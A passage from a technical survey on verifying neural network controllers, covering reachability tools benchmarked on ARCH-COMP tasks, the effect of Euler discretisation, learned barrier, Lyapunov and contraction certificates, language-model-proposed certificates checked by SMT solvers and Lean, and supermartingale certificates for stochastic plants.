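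CLIPPER normally computes one box per step, which is fast but discards these dependencies. If a box fails the specification, CLIPPER computes a tighter bound for that step through the graph. It can split the states at an intermediate step as well as the starting states. In tests on two tasks with 96 pieces each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

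CLIPPER can also split on individual neurons, but it never did on these benchmarks, where most of the error came from the plant. In the unicycle task, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were unstable during the first pass.

The test used 12 tasks on nine systems from ARCH-COMP 2025. Eight of the tasks have specifications that the study treats as true:

| Task | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly (MILP) |
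|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 12 s |
| TORA, staying in a safe range | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3.5 s | Inconclusive | Unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | Unsupported |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | Unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 50 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Unsupported |
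| Spacecraft docking | 40 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Unsupported |

CLIPPER proved six of these eight. On the other four tasks, whose specifications fail, it computed reachable sets in 0.1 to 14.6 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues count these four as solved too, giving CLIPPER 10 of 12 tasks and CORA eight. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks, probably because of the wrapping effect, since the vehicle's heading turns the reachable set while CLIPPER reports it as an upright box.

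The comparison with CORA and CROWN-Reach is less certain than the one with OvertPoly. CROWN-Reach had no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify it. The modified version failed on cruise control, which the original proves in three seconds on the continuous model. They did check the other tools' settings against those used in the competition, and they reran CORA after finding that its settings were too generic.

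CLIPPER also made some progress on a braking system that measures distance with a camera, which the proof models with an image-generating network. An earlier method had left 3,868 regions of the state space undecided, and CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe. Some of those proofs needed only a bound on how far the car could travel, without analysis of the network.

### What Euler steps change

All of these CLIPPER results are for simplified plants. The competition's discrete-time versions replace the continuous motion x′ = f(x) with forward Euler steps,

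x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·δ,

which assume that the rate of change stays constant for δ seconds. Three tasks that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved in continuous time have false specifications in the Euler version: the single pendulum and two versions of TORA. TORA is a cart on a spring, which a rotating weight inside the cart is supposed to steady.

The TORA equations show why. The cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ follow x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, where x₃ is the angle of the weight. Without the last term, the point (x₁, x₂) circles the origin at a constant distance. An Euler step of δ seconds multiplies that distance by √(1 + δ²), so with the listed step of 0.5 seconds, the distance triples in ten steps, as if the spring were adding energy. The weight can change x₂ by at most 0.05 per step, too little to compensate. From the second step on, the point is at least 0.97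 from the origin, while the farthest corner of the goal is 0.92 away. The point is not in the goal before then either, so no controller could meet this specification in the Euler model.

The same calculation casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six proofs. The remaining TORA task requires the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2, and the study lists a step of 1 second. With that step, the position after three steps is below −2.1 whatever the network outputs. Yet CLIPPER and four other tools reported proofs, so the experiments probably used a smaller step than the one listed. The published description still does not support the result.

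Euler steps do not always make a proof easier. None of the tools proved the quadrotor task with Euler steps, although CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the continuous version. A proof about an Euler model applies to the continuous plant only if someone also bounds the difference between the two and adds that bound to the computed sets.

### From a time limit to all time

The ARCH-COMP tasks stop after 0.4 to 40 seconds, but the same calculation can sometimes guarantee safety for all time. Let R_j be the set computed after j periods, and suppose that a later set R_k lies inside R_j. Every run is then back inside R_j after k periods, so the sets already computed from R_j onward also cover the next k − j periods, and the same reasoning applies to all later periods. If all the computed sets are safe, including those for the states between updates, the closed loop is safe for all time. Together these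 sets form an invariant.

For example, suppose x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w, where the disturbance w is between −0.1 and 0.1. If x starts between −1 and 1, it will be between −0.6 and 0.6 after one step. This new range lies inside the starting range, so x always stays between −1 and 1.

The argument requires the controller, plant equations and range of disturbances to stay the same over time. It also requires fairly precise reachable sets. For example, a square that rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks to 80% of its width at each step fits inside the original after two steps. Computing with zonotopes confirms this, but upright boxes grow at each step and never fit.

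### What "unknown" means

A hybrid system combines continuous change with discrete switches, like a thermostat that turns a heater on and off. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it can ever reach a given state. Even fairly simple hybrid systems can simulate a computer program, for instance by storing a counter n as the value 1/2ⁿ and halving it to add one. An algorithm that always decided reachability could then decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

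This applies to exact answers for general hybrid systems over unbounded time. Individual systems can still be easy, and some restricted problems can always be solved in principle. For example, with a ReLU network, a linear plant and a fixed number of discrete time steps, the entire run can be written as one finite formula that a MILP solver can decide, given enough time.

For the general problem, a sound tool must sometimes return "unknown" or run forever. More time or finer splitting may help, but no tool can guarantee this in advance. An "unknown" result is not evidence that the controller is unsafe. JuliaReach could not prove the full quadrotor task, but CORA proved it in 33 seconds. An engineer can try another set representation, look for a failing run by simulation, or accept a proof for a smaller starting set. If the controller brings the system too close to the unsafe set for any of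 these to succeed, it may need retraining.

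## Learning a certificate together with the controller

Reachability analysis follows the possible runs step by step and usually stops at a time limit. A certificate gives a guarantee for all time without following any runs. It is a function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities, which together imply a property of every run. For the braking car, the margin d − v²/10 is a certificate. For many other plants, engineers have to train one, often together with the controller.

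### Barrier functions

Let x′ = f(x) describe the closed loop, with the controller already built into f. Along a run, a function B of the state changes at the rate

B′(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x),

where ∇B is the vector of B's slopes in each state variable. This rate depends only on the current state, so computing it does not require a simulation.

B is a barrier function, which proves safety, if it meets three conditions:

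- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- B′(x) > 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Suppose some run reached an unsafe state. B would start at zero or above and end below zero. Since B changes continuously, it would equal zero at some last moment and be negative from then on. But the third condition makes B increase at that moment, so B would be positive just afterwards, which is a contradiction. Therefore no run reaches an unsafe state. In discrete time, the third condition becomes "if B is non-negative now, it is non-negative at the next step", and the proof is by induction.

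The third condition is a strict inequality because B′ ≥ 0 alone does not guarantee safety. If x′ = 1 and B = −x³, for example, then B′ = −3x² = 0 at x = 0, yet a run that starts at x = −1, where B = 1, passes through zero to states where B is negative. For smooth plants, B′ ≥ 0 is enough if ∇B is also nonzero wherever B = 0. The car's margin stays constant under braking, so a tool that requires the strict condition would reject it, although the car is safe.

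Another common condition is B′ ≥ −αB for some α > 0. It makes B·e^(αt) non-decreasing, so B can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. With α = 1 per second, the car may coast at 10 m/s only while its margin is at least 10 m, which means a gap of at least 20 m. A control barrier function is a B for which there is always an available action that satisfies the condition. Any controller that takes only such actions is safe. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general version of this condition.

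### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

A Lyapunov function V proves that runs settle at a target. If the target is at zero, V must satisfy V(0) = 0, with V(x) > 0 and V′(x) < 0 at every other state x.

Because V never increases, a run that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c. Suppose V levelled off at some value L > 0. The run would then stay among states with V between L and c. If these states form a closed and bounded set, V′ has a largest value −m on it, and −m is negative because the set excludes the target. V would fall by at least m every second and eventually drop below L, which is a contradiction. So V tends to zero, and the state tends to the target. When c is small, the states with V ≤ c all lie near the target, so a run that starts close enough to the target also stays near it.

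The states with V ≤ c form a sublevel set. The proof works only if this set is closed, bounded and entirely inside the region where the inequalities have been verified. The set is then part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which runs settle at the target.

A test system used by Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, shows how much smaller the sublevel set can be than the verified region:

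x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

The certified region of attraction may be far smaller than the disc on which a study reports verifying its Lyapunov function. For example, V = x² + 2500y² meets the Lyapunov conditions everywhere in the disc of radius 100, but a run that starts at (60, 60) leaves the disc almost at once, because x initially grows at 3,540 per second. V decreases while the run is in the disc, since the fall in y outweighs the growth in x, but nothing has been proved about V outside. V certifies convergence only from the largest sublevel set that fits in the disc. This set is an ellipse that reaches 100 in the x direction but only 2 in the y direction, and it covers 2% of the disc.

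### The training loop

Neural methods find certificates with the loop of counterexamples that a learner and an oracle exchange in CEGIS. Abate and colleagues train only V, for a plant whose controller is already fixed. One round goes as follows:

1. **Sample states.** The first set is random.
2. **Penalise violations.** At each sample s, the penalty is LR(V′(s) + ε) + LR(−V(s) + ε). Here LR(p) equals p if p is positive and a small multiple of p otherwise, so states that pass comfortably earn a small reward. The offset ε, set to 0.01, asks for a little more than the conditions require.
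3. **Train.** Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty.
4. **Query the engine.** An SMT solver looks for a state other than the target with V′ ≥ 0, and separately for one with V ≤ 0. If both answers are "unsat", the proof is complete.
5. **Add counterexamples.** The learner receives each violating state along with 20 random points near it, and the loop returns to step 3.

The extra points, which need not be violations themselves, keep the network from correcting one state and leaving its neighbours wrong.

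Suppose the learner can choose only c in V = x² + cy², for the system above on the disc of radius 100. It starts with c = 1. At (3, 2), V′ = 18 − 8c = 10, which is positive, so this state is a counterexample. Making V′ negative there requires c > 2.25. A second counterexample, at (50, 2), requires c > 625. At the worst states in the disc, c must exceed a value just under 2,500, so c = 2,500 works.

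To learn the controller too, the engineer also trains its weights in step 3. V′ depends on the controller through f, so the same penalty can be used to train both. For example, if x′ = x + u, with controller u = −kx and certificate V = px², then V′ = 2p(1 − k)x². When k < 1, this is positive for every p > 0 and x ≠ 0, so changing the certificate cannot help, but gradient descent can lower the penalty by raising k above 1.

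### From Neural Lyapunov Control to FOSSIL

Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao introduced this kind of loop for controllers in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together and used dReal as the oracle, so the plant's dynamics could include sines and other smooth functions.

Abate and colleagues gave up this generality to get exact answers, restricting themselves to polynomial plants and networks whose neurons compute polynomials, mostly squares. Z3, an SMT solver, decides polynomial formulas exactly, so every counterexample it finds is real. They also removed the constant terms from the network, which guarantees that V(0) = 0.

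On the two-variable system above, a network with two hidden neurons passed on the disc of radius 100 after two counterexamples. In a comparison on four systems with two or three variables, their method reached radii between 100 and 1,000 in 0.3 to 33 seconds. The 2019 method took 5 to 54 seconds for radius 1 and timed out on larger radii. This comparison covered only non-negative states and did not involve learning a controller. Deeper networks did not help in a further test on the first system, where all five two-layer networks timed out at radius 200.

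The same group at Oxford released FOSSIL in 2021, a tool that trains neural Lyapunov functions and barrier functions and checks them with SMT solvers. FOSSIL 2.0 followed in 2024 and also synthesises controllers.

### The hole around the target

The 2019 method excluded a small ball around the target from the proof, as do many later methods, because V′ is zero at the target and close to zero nearby. For x′ = −x and V = x², a counterexample would need −2x² ≥ 0 with x ≠ 0, which is impossible. But with a tolerance of 0.001, dReal can accept any x with −2x² ≥ −0.001 as a counterexample, which includes every x within 0.022 of zero. A smaller tolerance shrinks this range but doesn't remove it. If the engineer excludes all states within 0.1 of zero, −2x² is at most −0.02 on the rest, and dReal returns "unsat".

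The resulting proof establishes a weaker property called practical stability, which means that the state ends up near the target. For example, for the system x′ = 0.25x − 100x³, V = x² decreases at every state whose distance from zero is between 0.1 and 1, so the system passes the same test. Yet zero is unstable, and runs settle at 0.05 or −0.05.

A system guaranteed to stay "near" the target can still move farther from it than the radius of the hole, the unchecked region around the target. Suppose an engineer checks V = x² + 2500y² everywhere except within 0.1 of the target. A run could leave the hole at (0, 0.1), where V = 25. V cannot exceed 25 after that, but x can still reach 5. The guarantee therefore applies to the smallest sublevel set that contains the hole, which here extends 50 times as far from the target as the hole does.

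A tolerance in the inequality has a similar effect. An example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues checks, for a discrete-time system, that V at the next step is below 0.9V + 0.000001. Repeated steps bring V down to 0.00001, where the two terms balance, but the inequality does not force it any lower. If V is the squared distance to the target, the state ends up within about 0.003 of it. That is close enough for most machines, but the claim should state this distance rather than say that the state converges.

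### Reaching more dimensions

SMT solvers slow down quickly as states and neurons are added, so recent work changes both the training and the engine.

Random sampling is the first thing to fail as the number of dimensions grows. A ball fills 79% of the square around it in two dimensions, but only 0.25% of the box around it in ten. If the region of attraction is roughly a ball, then of 10,000 random states in the ten-dimensional box, only about 25 are states from which runs can settle. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) addresses this with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes a Lyapunov function that reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. During training, the method chooses new samples by taking gradient steps guided by its current estimate of this function, so the samples include states both inside and outside the region.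 The first stage produces a mostly working controller and a rough V, and the second refines them. The method also enlarges the box during training, so the initial choice of box does not limit the region it finds.

Certified training penalizes a verifier's upper bound on the worst violation over a whole box of states, rather than the violation at sampled states. If the bound reaches zero, the box is proved to contain no violation. Gradient descent can reduce the bound because linear bounds are differentiable. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) combines this training with box splitting, which network verifiers already use.

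**Contraction metrics.** A Lyapunov function compares a run with a fixed target. A contraction metric compares two runs with each other and proves that the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). This suits a drone that has to follow a moving reference. The metric is a matrix M(x) that defines distance near each state, and the condition is

MJ + JᵀM + M′ + 2cM ⪯ 0,

where J contains the slopes of f, M′ is the rate at which M changes along a run, and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

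Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a metric together for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The verified region spans 10 m either way in position, 5 m/s in velocity and 22.5 degrees in roll and pitch, assuming metric units. They started from a region 1% as wide and enlarged it each time the penalty reached zero.

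Two mathematical techniques made it feasible to prove contraction. The first is to rearrange the contraction condition before bounding it. In a one-variable example, interval arithmetic on the standard form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove contraction. Regrouping the terms gives a range from −5 to 0, which does prove it. The second is a 1994 theorem that reduces the number of checks. For a ten-by-ten matrix with 100 uncertain entries, checking every combination of extreme values would take more than 10³⁰ checks. With the theorem, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 are enough.

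The guarantee holds only while runs stay inside the region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that they do. In their simulations, some runs left the region and came back. They give a simple bound on how close to the reference a run must start. For a drone hovering at the centre of the region, the bound is about 0.056, so an error in position alone could be at most 5.6 cm. A calculation with the learned metric itself might allow more. Harapanahalli and colleagues also leave limits on the motors to future work.

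In 2025, Nikolaus Vertovec and colleagues applied linear bound propagation to neural barrier functions. Their method proves that a suitable action exists at every relevant state, rather than checking one particular controller.

ReLU networks complicate verification because they have kinks where ∇B does not exist. Zhang and colleagues give the example B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| for the plant x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂, with no limit on u. Wherever ∇B exists, a strong enough push towards x₁ = 0 makes B increase. At the kink (0, 1), x₁ is already zero, so any push lowers B, while x₂ grows at 5 per second and carries the state out of the set where B ≥ 0. A verifier that checks only the smooth parts would accept this barrier. Zhang and colleagues derive exact conditions that also cover the kinks.

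### A language model proposes the barrier

A language model can serve as the learner in place of a neural network in training. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) prompts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a certificate and a controller as formulas. It tests the formulas on about 5,000 sampled states, then tries to prove each condition separately. If a condition fails, the model receives the counterexample and proposes new formulas, up to five times.

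Their running example is a plant with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀
x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

Runs start within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). Both actions must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

B is zero on the circle of radius 1, so the claim is that no run crosses this circle outwards. That leaves four conditions to prove:

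| Condition | Why it holds | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| The actions stay between −1 and 1 | Neither formula can exceed ½ in size | cvc5 |
| B ≥ 0 at the start | B is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 | Z3 |
| B < 0 at unsafe states | They are all at least 1.8 from the origin | Z3 |
| B′ > 0 on the circle | See below | Lean |

cvc5 is another SMT solver. The fourth condition contains a cosine, which Z3 does not support. dReal does, but it needs limits on every variable, and the specification allows the whole plane. That left only cvc5, which timed out after 30 seconds.

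The system then passed the condition to Lean, a proof assistant, with the language model writing the proof. The first attempt cited a lemma under an incomplete name and the second used a lemma incorrectly. Lean accepted the third. On the circle, with q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁²,

B′ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

Since x₁² + x₂² = 1, both denominators are at most 2, so the first two terms add up to at least 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most ½ in absolute value and q is between −1.4 and −1.2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, so B′ is at least 0.3.

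An engineer could probably have used dReal here instead of Lean. Every point on the circle has both coordinates between −1 and 1, so adding these limits to the query would let dReal accept it without changing its meaning. A margin of 0.3 is far larger than the tolerance of 0.001 that Cao and colleagues used for dReal.

### What survives under exact conditions

Cao and colleagues assembled 105 systems, and LLM2Cert verified 81 of them, averaging about eight minutes per success. They report that a single proposal without feedback verified 63, but they got this figure by counting the full runs that succeeded without feedback, not from a separate experiment. With feedback, LLM2Cert verified 57 systems using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean.

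SMT solvers and Lean fail on different problems. Cao and colleagues tried each alone on the 81 successful certificates. The SMT solvers proved all 41 certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. Lean proved 30 of the 41 and 34 of the 40, but took minutes where the solvers took seconds.

They also ran five earlier methods, with a limit of 40 minutes per system. The table's third column counts the certificates that passed under each method's own conditions, which may exclude a ball around the target or accept delta-sat as a proof. The fourth column counts those that still passed without these allowances.

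| Method | Systems it supports | Verified on its own terms | Passed exact conditions | LLM2Cert on the same systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials found and checked with Z3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Neural barriers with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF, polynomial networks with SOS | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
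| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

Four of the eight lost certificates ended in delta-sat answers. The other four came from SynNLF, which checks its certificates with floating-point SOS programming, and they failed a stricter version of that check. All eight may still be valid. In LLM2Cert's own run, eight conditions came back as delta-sat, and Lean then proved every one of them. The older methods' certificates were not tried in Lean, so at least 11 of them were valid.

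FOSSIL 2.0's result looks poor, but inexperience with the tool probably doesn't explain it, since Alessandro Abate co-wrote both FOSSIL 2.0 and LLM2Cert. The earlier methods verified two systems that LLM2Cert could not.

LLM2Cert verified 66 of 80 systems taken from earlier literature, but only 8 of 14 harder new ones, which have five to ten interacting variables and non-polynomial equations. Of the 24 failures overall, at least 19 were timeouts, including six in which the model never produced a usable formula.

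### The comparison with BarrierBench

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) had already paired language models with SMT solvers to find barrier functions. Its benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight variables, and 68 of them also need a controller. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the paper's system solved 90 of the 100, compared with 41 from a single prompt. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17. The choice of model affects how many barriers the system finds, but not how the solver checks them.

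The score of 90 out of 100 was achieved on easier systems than LLM2Cert's 81 out of 105, so it is not a better result. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 systems for their own benchmark. They dropped 54 because the controller could cancel the nonlinear terms, or because the extra variables were linear or barely affected the rest. One of Taheri and colleagues' examples has four variables and four unlimited actions, one for each variable. The controller adds 0.8 sin x₁ to offset most of a −0.95 sin x₁ term in the plant and pushes every variable back to zero.

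Similar systems may also have inflated LLM2Cert's score, because it looks up earlier solutions to similar problems before it proposes a barrier. Just over half of its successes came on the first try. When a solver cannot handle a function, LLM2Cert may replace the function with a Taylor polynomial, and the proof then needs an error bound, as with Euler steps. LLM2Cert did verify eight of the ten systems that Taheri and colleagues had left unsolved.

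### Reading a failed attempt

When the training and verification loop fails, a counterexample proves only that this certificate is not valid for this controller. Simulating the closed loop from the counterexample helps the engineer decide which of the two to change. If the run breaks the specification, no valid certificate for this controller can cover that state. Either the controller needs more training or no controller could meet the specification from that state, in which case the engineer has to change the starting set or the plant.

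If the run behaves well, the certificate is the likelier culprit. Suppose someone switched off the controller in the LLM2Cert example and kept the barrier. At x₁ = x₂ ≈ 0.71, B′ is about −0.3, so the barrier fails, and it would be natural to conclude that the plant needs a controller. But the plant is safe without one. Its energy,

E = x₂²/2 + 0.15x₁² + 0.025x₁⁴,

changes at the rate −0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂², which is never positive. E is at most 0.18 at the start and at least 0.675 at any unsafe state, so no run can get from one to the other. The circle was simply the wrong shape.

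When the class of functions is too small, by contrast, either the learner cannot fit the counterexamples it already has, however long it trains, or each new counterexample pushes a parameter further towards its limit. In the example with V = x² + cy², a learner restricted to c ≤ 100 would get stuck in this way on the disc of radius 100. On the whole plane, no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for that system, but ln(1 + x²) + y² is. Gradient descent can also get stuck when a solution exists, so restarting from different weights is worth trying before changing the class.

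A timeout doesn't show that the controller or the certificate is wrong, and waiting longer seldom helps. With a limit of 30 seconds per condition, SMT solvers proved 58 of LLM2Cert's 81 successful certificates, and raising the limit to 15 minutes proved one more. Switching to another engine, adding bounds that the other conditions already imply, or training for a larger margin is more likely to work. A state reported with a delta-sat answer belongs in the training data if it violates the original condition.

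## Guarantees when the plant is random or known only from data

The certificates in the previous section assume that the engineer knows the plant's equations and that they contain no randomness. Many real plants break at least one of these assumptions. Consider a cart on a pier that moves in steps of 1 m. It starts 3 m from its goal, and the open end of the pier is 10 m from the goal. At each step, the controller moves the cart 1 m towards the goal with probability 0.75, but with probability 0.25 a gust pushes it 1 m the other way. "The cart is safe" could mean any of these:

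| Claim | Does it hold for the cart? |
|---|---|
| No allowed disturbance causes a fall | No, because seven gusts in a row push the cart off the pier |
| Under a known random model, a fall has probability at most 1% | Yes, the exact figure is 0.04% |
| With 95% confidence, based on sampled runs, a fall has probability at most 1% | An engineer can claim this after 300 independent runs without a fall, without knowing how often gusts occur |

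The 95% in the last row means that if the true probability of a fall were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a fall.

### Supermartingale certificates

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) uses SMT solvers to verify deterministic certificates, which have level sets that no run can leave. A gust can push the cart out of almost any set, so a certificate for a random plant only has to improve on average. Its value along a run is then a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given its history, is never more than its present value.

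Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use such a quantity to prove that the plant reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. For a probability of at least 0.99, a function V of the state has to meet four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 100 at every unsafe state, where 100 is 1/(1 − 0.99).
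- For some ε > 0, the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε, at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 100.

For the cart, let x be the distance to the goal and V(x) = 2^(x−3). V is 1 at the start and 128 at the end of the pier. A step forward halves V and a gust doubles it, so the expected next value is (0.75 × ½ + 0.25 × 2)V = 0.875V. V is at least ¼ outside the goal, so it falls by at least 1/32 per step on average.

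The bound follows from a short argument:

1. Follow V along a run. If the run reaches the goal, set the value to 0 from then on. If V reaches 100 first, hold the value there. The result, M, is a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less and is never negative.
2. The expected value of M after t steps is therefore at most 1.
3. Let q be the probability that V has reached 100 by step t, before the goal. Those runs contribute at least 100q to the expected value and the others contribute at least 0, so 100q ≤ 1.
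4. This holds for every t, so the probability that V ever reaches 100 before the goal is at most 1/100. This result is called Ville's inequality.
5. Until a run reaches the goal or V reaches 100, the expected value falls by at least ε per step. It starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so this takes at most 1/ε steps on average. Every run therefore ends one way or the other with probability 1, and at least 99% of the probability belongs to the goal.

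The cart's certificate gives an upper bound of 1/128, or 0.8%, on the probability of a fall, which is about 18 times the true value. A steeper function, 2.9^(x−3), lowers the bound to 0.06%.

### Checking the certificate on a grid

Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee represent both V and the controller as neural networks and train them in a loop with a verifier. The verifier uses interval arithmetic to check the conditions on starting and unsafe states. The expected decrease is harder to check because no formula gives the average of a network over random noise. The verifier therefore cuts the range of the noise into small cells, bounds V on each and weights the bounds by the cells' probabilities, which requires a known noise distribution.

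The verifier does this only at the points of a grid and extends the result to other states with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough that at each relevant grid point

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, plant and controller. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V·τ, and changes its expected value at the next step by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)·τ. The margin τK covers both changes. Grid points that fail the check become counterexamples for training, and the verifier refines the grid.

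Proving a high probability this way takes a lot of computation. If the starting and unsafe states are 1 unit apart, V has to rise from 1 to 100 over that distance, so L_V is at least 99. With L_f = L_π = 1, K is at least 297. Where V falls by 0.1 on average, τ has to be below 0.00034. A uniform grid that fine needs about nine million points for a unit square and nearly 90 billion for a unit cube.

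Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, reduce the computation by training the logarithm of V. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 4.6 for a probability of 0.99, and to 13.8 for 0.999999, where V would have to reach a million. The cart's certificate becomes a straight line, 0.69(x − 3). They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for networks, which lowers the bound from 10 to 4 in one small example. On a pendulum task, the two changes together raised the probability their software could prove from at most 80% to 99.9999%.

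### How far the proofs reach

Some plants need a continuous-time model, in which noise acts at every instant. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, handle these with a similar certificate. For a plant with one state variable, drift f and noise of size g, the average rate of change of V is

f·dV/dx + ½g²·d²V/dx².

For the system dx = f dt + g dW with f = −x and g = 0.1, the expected rate of change of V = x² is −2x² + 0.01, which is positive within about 0.07 of the target x = 0. Noise keeps the state from settling at the target, so the goal set has to include that region. The method uses certified training on cells of the state space.

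| Study | System | State variables | Proved probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Three tasks, including a pendulum | 2 | 90.4% to 93.3% | Limit of 3 hours |
| Badings and colleagues | The same three tasks and a harder variant | 2 | 99.9999% | Under 3 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes |
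| Badings and colleagues | Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Within 90 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% | 23 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

The five-variable result is less impressive than it looks. It is for geometric Brownian motion, which has a linear drift and which Kong and colleagues chose because it extends easily to more variables. Their nonlinear examples have two or three variables. The tilt-rotor result is more useful for control, since they trained the controller and certificate together. Every simulated run of the aircraft reached its goal safely, so the proved 95% probably understates its reliability.

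These certificates don't directly bound the probability of success by a deadline. The cart almost always reaches its goal eventually, but does so within three steps only 42% of the time. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a separate function for each number of steps remaining. Apart from small allowances for error, each function is a lower bound on the probability of success within that many steps, and its value is at most the expected value, after one step, of the function for one fewer step. The allowances add up, so an allowance of 0.0001 at each of 100 steps lowers the proved probability by 0.01. The paper searches for polynomial functions with sum-of-squares programming, so no neural network has to be verified.

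Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many of its methods estimate a value function, the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward is for being in the goal, this value rises on average until the plant gets there, so a constant minus the value falls. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitable rewards make this difference a valid certificate for a wide range of specifications. The theorem covers only properties that hold with probability 1, which excludes the cart on its pier, and it requires a limit on the expected time to reach the rewarded states. The experiments used a small grid world where the value function could be computed exactly, whereas a neural network's estimate would still need to be checked.

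### Checking only sampled states

For plants with more variables, Kong and colleagues also check the certificate at random states instead of on cells. They fix all but the last layer of the certificate network, then choose that layer's weights so that the conditions hold at every sample. This is scenario optimisation. With d adjustable weights and

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

independent samples, the conditions hold with confidence 1 − δ everywhere except on a set of probability at most ε under the sampling distribution. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. With a million samples, they handled a ten-variable system in 94 seconds, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.00013.

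They also report a reach-avoid probability above 0.9999 for this system, but that figure holds only if the conditions are also true on the exceptional set. Runs might pass through that set often despite its small volume, because in ten dimensions a box with 0.013% of the whole region's volume can be 41% as wide as the region in every direction. The result therefore shows that the certificate is nearly valid, but it does not prove any limit on the probability of failure.

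### When the plant model comes from data

A proof can treat the errors in a model fitted to data as a disturbance if they have a known bound. Suppose the fitted model of the braking car from earlier sections gives a braking rate of 5 m/s², and the true rate is within 0.25 m/s² of that. The car then needs at most 10²/(2 × 4.75) = 10.53 m to stop from 10 m/s, so braking at 10.6 m is safe for every plant within the bound.

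A supermartingale certificate needs a similar margin. If the model's predicted next state can be off by e, the expected next value of V can be off by L_V·e. With L_V = 99, an error of only 0.001 can cancel an expected decrease of about 0.1. Steep certificates are therefore more sensitive to modelling errors, and they also take more computation to check.

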